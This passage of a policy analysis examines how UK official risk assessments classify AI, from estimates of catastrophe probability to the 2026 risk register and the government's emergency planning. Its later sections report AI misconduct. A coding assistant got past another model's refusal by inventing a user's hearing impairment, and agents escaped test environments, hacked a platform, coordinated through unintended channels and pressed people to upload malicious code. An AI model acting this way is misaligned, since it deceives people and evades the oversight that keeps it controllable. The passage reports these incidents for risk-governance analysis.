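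*Future Proof* nevertheless uses the official language. It recommends the new institute partly because it would give more attention to risks that are "low-probability but highly destructive", and it praises the government for promising to plan for low-probability catastrophes. But it also prints Ord's one-in-six estimate, which is not a low probability. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) likewise introduced the report as a response to "low-probability but high-consequence risks".

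Much of the contradiction comes from using different time spans. Ord and colleagues wrote that the chance of an extreme risk materialising is relatively small in any given year, but uncomfortably high over the lives of today's adults, their children and their grandchildren. A one in six chance over a century, spread evenly, is about 0.18% a year, or 0.9% over five years. That scores 2 for likelihood on the 2026 risk matrix, and a risk with that score and the top score for impact would be in the same corner as a nuclear accident. Ord's one in ten for AI is about 0.5% over five years, which also scores 2. An official could therefore accept both of Ord's estimates and still call the risks low-probability.

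The danger from AI, however, is unlikely to be spread evenly over time. If the whole one-in-ten risk fell within twenty years, while companies were first building AI systems more capable than people, the chance in any five of those years would be about 2.6%. That scores 3 for likelihood, too high for the strict definition of a HILP risk. Ord's figures cover only existential catastrophes, but an AI disaster that killed a few thousand people would get the same top impact score and is presumably more likely.

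Campaigners still had practical reasons to use the official term. The government had already promised to plan for low-probability catastrophes, so campaigners could press it to keep that promise. The expected-loss argument also works for ministers who think Ord's estimate is far too high. If an existential catastrophe would kill everyone and had a one in 600 chance of happening this century, a hundredth of his figure, expected deaths in Britain would still exceed 100,000.

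Ord went further and told the Lords that better management of extreme risks had an expected value of "saving millions of lives". That figure depends heavily on whose lives are counted. On his estimate of the risk, and again assuming everyone would die, lowering it by a thousandth would save more than a million expected lives worldwide but only about 11,000 in Britain. A British official weighing the proposal against domestic spending might reasonably use the smaller number. Even then, £8.26 million a year for a century would come to about £75,000 a life, which is cheap, but only if a small British team could lower a global risk by a thousandth.

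The official term also had a disadvantage for CLTR, because it implied that the risks were unlikely, which Ord disputed. Under the 2012 rules, a low-probability risk might not need its own plan, so a campaigner who used the term gave officials a reason to do less. An annex to Ord's evidence, taken from a paper by Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, uses a better term, "high-uncertainty risks", for risks whose likelihood is difficult to estimate. This term describes AI more accurately and does not imply that anyone has measured the probability and found it small.

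### From watching AI to preparing for emergencies

CLTR's later work on AI relies less on estimates of probability. In August 2023, CLTR and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), a guide for policymakers. As CMS Law-Now's *A roadmap to a resilient AI ecosystem* (2023) explains, the guide found the UK inadequately resilient to AI risks and sorted them by when they arise: while developers design, train and test a system, when people first use it, or over the longer term. Officials can use this scheme to see where they might intervene without first agreeing on how likely each risk is, but it does not rank the risks by priority.

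In 2024, CLTR went on to propose a better system for reporting AI incidents. According to UKAuthority's *Thinktank advocates reporting system for AI incidents*, CLTR feared that the government's technology department would miss failures of AI in public services, misuse of AI systems, and harm from AI companions and therapists. Incident reports can record near misses, which the Blackett panel had wanted departments to review. They are also one of the few ways to replace guesses about likelihood with data.

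In *Preparing for AI security incidents*, published on 30 September 2025, CLTR turned to what ministers could do after an incident. Nathan Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary, describes a framework with four aims, modelled on Britain's approach to biological security. Under it, government should get information about threats from advanced AI, make sure companies and departments manage known threats, rehearse its response with AI companies, and have the legal power to direct those companies in a crisis. Ministers could demand information and, if necessary, restrict access to a model. The summary says both that the risk of major incidents is growing and that COVID-19 showed why it is important to prepare for "unlikely but high-impact scenarios", so the ambiguity over "low" remained.

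The report made 34 proposals for a long-delayed AI bill. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote it, told TIME that ministers might pull levers in an emergency and find them "not really attached to anything". He also said that preparing for emergencies meant accepting that more dangerous models would be more widely available than anyone would ideally want. The proposals therefore dealt more with AI's consequences than with the models themselves, which made them easier to reconcile with the government's hopes for economic growth and good relations with the United States.

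Emergency powers suit a risk of unknown probability because they impose little burden until someone uses them. They are less useful if the damage is done before officials notice, or if anyone can download and run the model, since no company could then withdraw it. CLTR's older case for prevention still matters for such disasters.

By early 2026 CLTR was working on loss of control, which the Lords' 2026 summary left out. Longterm Wiki's *AI*, a stored copy of CLTR's publications list, includes a February paper on how the government could manage this risk and another introducing the Loss of Control Observatory. In April, CLTR's *Scheming in the wild* (2026) described the observatory's method. Researchers collect conversations with AI systems that users posted on X and other public sites, and look for evidence of scheming, which they define as "covertly pursuing misaligned goals". They also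 count behaviour that resembles scheming or might lead to it.

They found nearly 700 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, according to the news site Common Dreams. In one, Google's Gemini refused to transcribe a video for Anthropic's coding assistant, which got round the refusal by pretending that the user had a hearing impairment. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor gives a July 2026 count of more than 300, nearly double June's. Eastern Eye (2026) reported more than 1,600 for the year so far.

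These figures show that AI systems sometimes deceive people or ignore instructions in ordinary use, not only in laboratory tests. They do not measure the probability of a catastrophe. Most of the 2026 reports came from software developers posting on X, so the count misses anything users failed to notice, including the most successful deceptions. The count could also rise simply because more people were using AI agents or posting about them. To tell whether the systems were getting worse, researchers would need to know how many tasks the systems had carried out.

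CLTR wants the government to make incident reporting compulsory, according to PhoneArena's *Rogue AI is out of control regulators call for emergency measures*. AI companies know roughly how much people use their systems, so if the rules also required them to disclose this usage, officials could calculate an incident rate and see whether it was rising.

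## How AI is classed in official risk assessments

The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, which builds up slowly, rather than an acute one. AI therefore has no likelihood score or place on the risk matrix. The government's risk register gives no probability for an AI catastrophe, though campaigners may call one a low-probability event. Since the summer of 2026, however, ministers have been preparing for emergencies caused by AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. Such an emergency would fit the government's definition of an acute risk.

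### From the 2021 strategies to the 2023 register

Two documents from 2021 suggested that AI might enter the register as a HILP risk. The Integrated Review of security and foreign policy, published that March, referred to "low-probability, catastrophic-impact" threats. The National AI Strategy, published later that year, said the government took the long-term risk of non-aligned AI seriously.

AI appeared in the next register, in August 2023. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, reported that this was the first time. But the government restricted that edition to acute risks, so AI appeared without a score. The government said that leaving out chronic risks made the register easier for emergency planners to use, and that it was setting up a separate process for those risks. The BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK* reported that the AI dangers in the register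 were misinformation, disinformation and a loss of economic competitiveness.

The decision was sensible for those dangers. Emergency planners can do little about declining competitiveness, which happens gradually rather than on a particular day. But AI can also cause sudden harm, and the government had acknowledged that AI's risks were both chronic and acute.

CLTR's *Response to the National Risk Register 2023* (2023) objected that AI was missing from the acute risks, although it could worsen accidents, cyber attacks and disinformation. These were all existing dangers, and the response did not ask for an entry on loss of control, so the government could later meet much of the objection by taking account of AI when it scored other risks. CLTR also wanted the new process for chronic risks to include extreme ones and to look 15 to 25 years ahead.

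### The Chronic Risks Analysis of 2025

The separate process took two years to produce a public document, the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. It covers 26 risks, from climate change to skills shortages. The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science devised a new method for it because they thought "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments" worked less well for systemic and enduring problems. Officials gathered published evidence, which academics and other departments challenged. Officials then used workshops and existing government scenarios to explore how each risk might develop, and mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to interact.

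The government encourages other organisations to do something similar. It suggests that they pick several chronic risks, perhaps at random, write short scenarios in which the risks combine, and follow the most challenging one from a year ahead to twenty years and beyond. In its example, AI-designed ransomware makes cyber attacks more frequent and severe while firms cannot recruit enough people to defend themselves. An exercise like this can expose weaknesses in a plan, but a council could not use it to decide whether to prepare for the ransomware before a flood.

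Leaving out probabilities has an advantage, since the Lords had found many official likelihoods to be uncertain. But it also means that nobody can compare AI with the risks on the matrix, which shows the risks the government considers most serious.

The AI entry concentrates on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In its definition, the UK Government warns that rapid advances could outpace safety measures. The evidence is mostly about more familiar problems, including biased outputs, fraud, child sexual abuse material, disinformation, and lower tax revenue if automation reduces employment. Officials expected that easily available models could help less sophisticated attackers, and that an arms race between countries could make it harder to agree on controlling misuse. They did not list loss of control among the vulnerabilities or possible futures.

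The entry will also date quickly. According to the same analysis, the computing power used to train AI models was doubling every three to four months, an eight- to sixteenfold increase each year. Yet the government called the analysis a snapshot and planned the next one before the end of the Parliament. The NSRA had already become what the government calls a "dynamic assessment process", in which officials can update a risk as often as they need to. The government had therefore put one of its fastest-changing risks in the document it updates less often, although the 2021 Lords committee had asked officials to reassess fast-moving risks more than once a year.

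### Loss of control and the 2026 register

The Lords debated superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in January 2026. The following month an MP asked the Cabinet Office whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not say yes or no in his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026). He replied that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the technology department kept its own AI risk register, which included loss-of-control scenarios.

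Officials had therefore written such scenarios, but in a departmental register rather than the national one. This matters because coping with an AI emergency would fall mostly to departments other than the technology department. On the same day, an MP asked how the government coordinated preparations for loss of control. In reply, the minister Kanishka Narayan cited research at the AI Security Institute (AISI) and a fund of up to £27 million for work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, but he named no mechanism for coordinating departments (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

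The new register appeared in July. The 2025 edition had listed 89 risks, none of them an AI event. Defence Online (2026) reported that the 2026 edition added seven, and the UK government describes them in its guide:

- cyber attacks on water infrastructure
- cyber attacks on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- a "digital resilience failure", which draws on the global IT outage of July 2024
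- interference in democracy
- serious disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network

AI could play a part in several of the register's 87 standalone risks, but none is itself an AI event.

The guide lists AI as an example of a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance, and also as something that makes acute risks worse. For example, AI can automate cyber attacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. Departments must now show how chronic risks such as AI affect each acute risk they own, which meets much of what CLTR asked for in 2023. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a Cabinet Office progress report published with the register, also places AI under "longer term challenges", with risks to the economy, jobs and social trust.

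Like AI, climate change is classed as a chronic risk, but the sudden events it makes worse, such as heatwaves and floods, have their own entries and scores in the register. The register also has entries for cyber attacks, which cover those assisted by AI. The scheme falls short on loss of control, which has no such entry. No department owns an existing risk whose score could be raised to account for an AI system evading human oversight without an attacker directing it.

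### What the classification changes

| | Acute risk | Chronic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Public document | National Risk Register | Chronic Risks Analysis |
| What officials assess | A reasonable worst-case scenario | Current evidence and several possible futures |
| Likelihood | A percentage over two or five years | None |
| Impact | A score from 1 to 5 | A description |
| Place on the risk matrix | Yes | No |
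| Updates | As often as needed | New edition planned before the end of the Parliament |

In practice, this mainly affects people outside Whitehall. Emergency services and other local bodies plan together in England's 38 local resilience forums, using the NSRA. The public register also lists the capabilities responders would need for each risk. A forum can therefore use it to check whether it could cope with a cyber attack on the health system, but it has no equivalent scenario for AI agents that spread through hospital networks without being told to.

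The government would probably answer that it plans for consequences, not causes. A hospital without working computers needs paper records and somewhere to send its patients, whoever or whatever shut the computers down. This argument works well for patient care but less well for ending the emergency, because how to end it can depend on the cause. Police can arrest a criminal gang, but to stop a group of AI agents, officials might need the developer to shut down a model within hours. They would need to know beforehand whom to call and whether they could compel the company to act, and preparing a written scenario would require someone to find out.

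### How likely a catastrophe is

In February 2024, a House of Lords committee reporting on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, concluded that fears of human extinction from AI were exaggerated. It did not rule out a lesser catastrophe, but thought one less likely than more immediate harms. On that view, AI would be an ordinary HILP risk.

An Australian study shows what might happen if officials scored AI as an acute risk. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes how its researchers asked 64 experts in AI and governance to assess five threats from AI using the British method. The threats were unreliable AI agents, agents that exceed their authority, misuse of models that anyone can download and modify, easier access to dangerous capabilities, and loss of control. For each threat, the experts estimated the chance of at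 least "moderate" harm (more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in costs) within five years, and then how severe the harm would be if it occurred.

The experts gave top priority to access to dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to build biological weapons or carry out advanced cyber attacks. They estimated its likelihood at 40–50% and its severity at 201–1,000 deaths, or $2–20 billion in damage, a year in Australia. On the British five-year scale, that would score 5 for likelihood and, based on deaths, 4 for impact. However, Britain scores malicious risks over two years. At a constant rate, a 40–50% chance over five years is about 18–24% over two, which would lower the likelihood score to 4.

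The experts gave loss of control a 10–20% chance. The Strategist calls this comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence, by the standard of the British assessment. The likelihoods overlap, since a pandemic has a 5–25% chance on the 2026 matrix, but that figure is for one catastrophic scenario, while the figure for loss of control covers any incident with ten or more deaths. If one in ten such incidents proved catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophe would be 1–2% in five years, which is still too high for the strict definition of a HILP risk. If only one in fifty did, the chance would be 0.2–0.4%, and loss of control would belong beside a nuclear accident on the matrix.

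The study therefore does not settle whether "low probability" is right for AI, but it shows that experts can score AI with the existing method. Between 78% and 93% of them, depending on the threat, also rated Australia's current measures as inadequate. That judgement is arguably more useful than the likelihood scores, because it concerns existing measures, which others can check.

A larger set of estimates, in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), is more alarming and harder to believe. Experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if present trends continued. Their examples of catastrophic harm were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, though the financial threshold is much easier to reach. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be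 about 85%. The real figure implied by the estimates is lower because the risks surely overlap, since a single disaster could involve several of them. Even so, a 10% chance would score 4 for likelihood in Britain's risk assessments, the same as a pandemic.

Like Ord, the experts in both studies had no record of past AI catastrophes to work from. Their estimates may reflect who agreed to take part as much as the risk. But that lack of a record makes it just as hard to justify confidence that the probability is low.

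The government's own specialists have become more worried. In a letter that Prime Minister Andy Burnham made public on 30 November 2026, AISI wrote that it was "highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. AISI was describing a gradual trend, which fits the government's definition of a chronic risk, but the trend could end in a sudden emergency. The institute's judgement is hard to reconcile with a settled low score, although it gave no figure that officials could put on the matrix.

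### Preparing for incidents with AI agents

In July 2026, the month the new register came out, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, wrote to Narayan about the incident on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what rules required companies to report such incidents and whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough.

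Three days later Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament about several incidents over the summer at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself. One agent had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents had coordinated for several days through channels nobody had meant them to have. Some had tried to get people to do things for them, such as uploading malicious code.

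Narayan gave reasons not to read too much into this. All the incidents began in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced, and some of the agents had been told they were in a simulation and kept operating on that assumption after they reached the real internet. He said existing best practice and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. But he also said the affected organisations had all met their jurisdictions' cyber security standards, which were evidently not enough to prevent the incidents.

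For a risk assessor, these are near misses. They do not show how likely a catastrophe is, but they weaken the case for treating loss of control as purely speculative. They also came as AI capabilities were growing rapidly. AISI had found that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, a roughly fivefold increase each year, and that most recent models were well ahead of that trend.

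The government had already committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological security and one to build the capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. On 12 October, in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), it promised to explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services from AI risks, and named loss of control as one of those risks. It also said that the National Cyber Security Centre and AISI would work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents, and that the government would look at how organisations could identify and report near misses.

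The Cabinet Office's reason, that a major incident could unfold faster and more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle, would equally justify putting AI agents in the register. In March, Narayan had answered an MP's question about preparing for loss of control by citing research projects. By October he had a seat at the cabinet table and was planning for emergencies, so in that sense planning has moved ahead of the classification.

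Most of the October measures, though, were promises to explore, examine or consider something. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) recalled that early laws to protect children in factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it appointed four inspectors in 1833. Likewise, new powers for AI emergencies will be of limited use unless officials have the skills to use them and have practised doing so.

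On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and called for an international agreement to keep AI under human control. The recent Budget had added £500 million for testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences.

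Much of the detailed work still treats AI as something that makes cyber attacks worse, with good reason. According to The Straits Times, Burnham said that there had been more AI-assisted cyber attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, and that there was evidence AI was involved in an attack that had just forced the work and pensions ministry's services offline. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make organisations report serious attacks within 24 hours. The Prime Minister's Office says the bill covers essential services, data centres and managed IT providers. It does not mention AI developers, although the summer's incidents began in testing and development environments like theirs.
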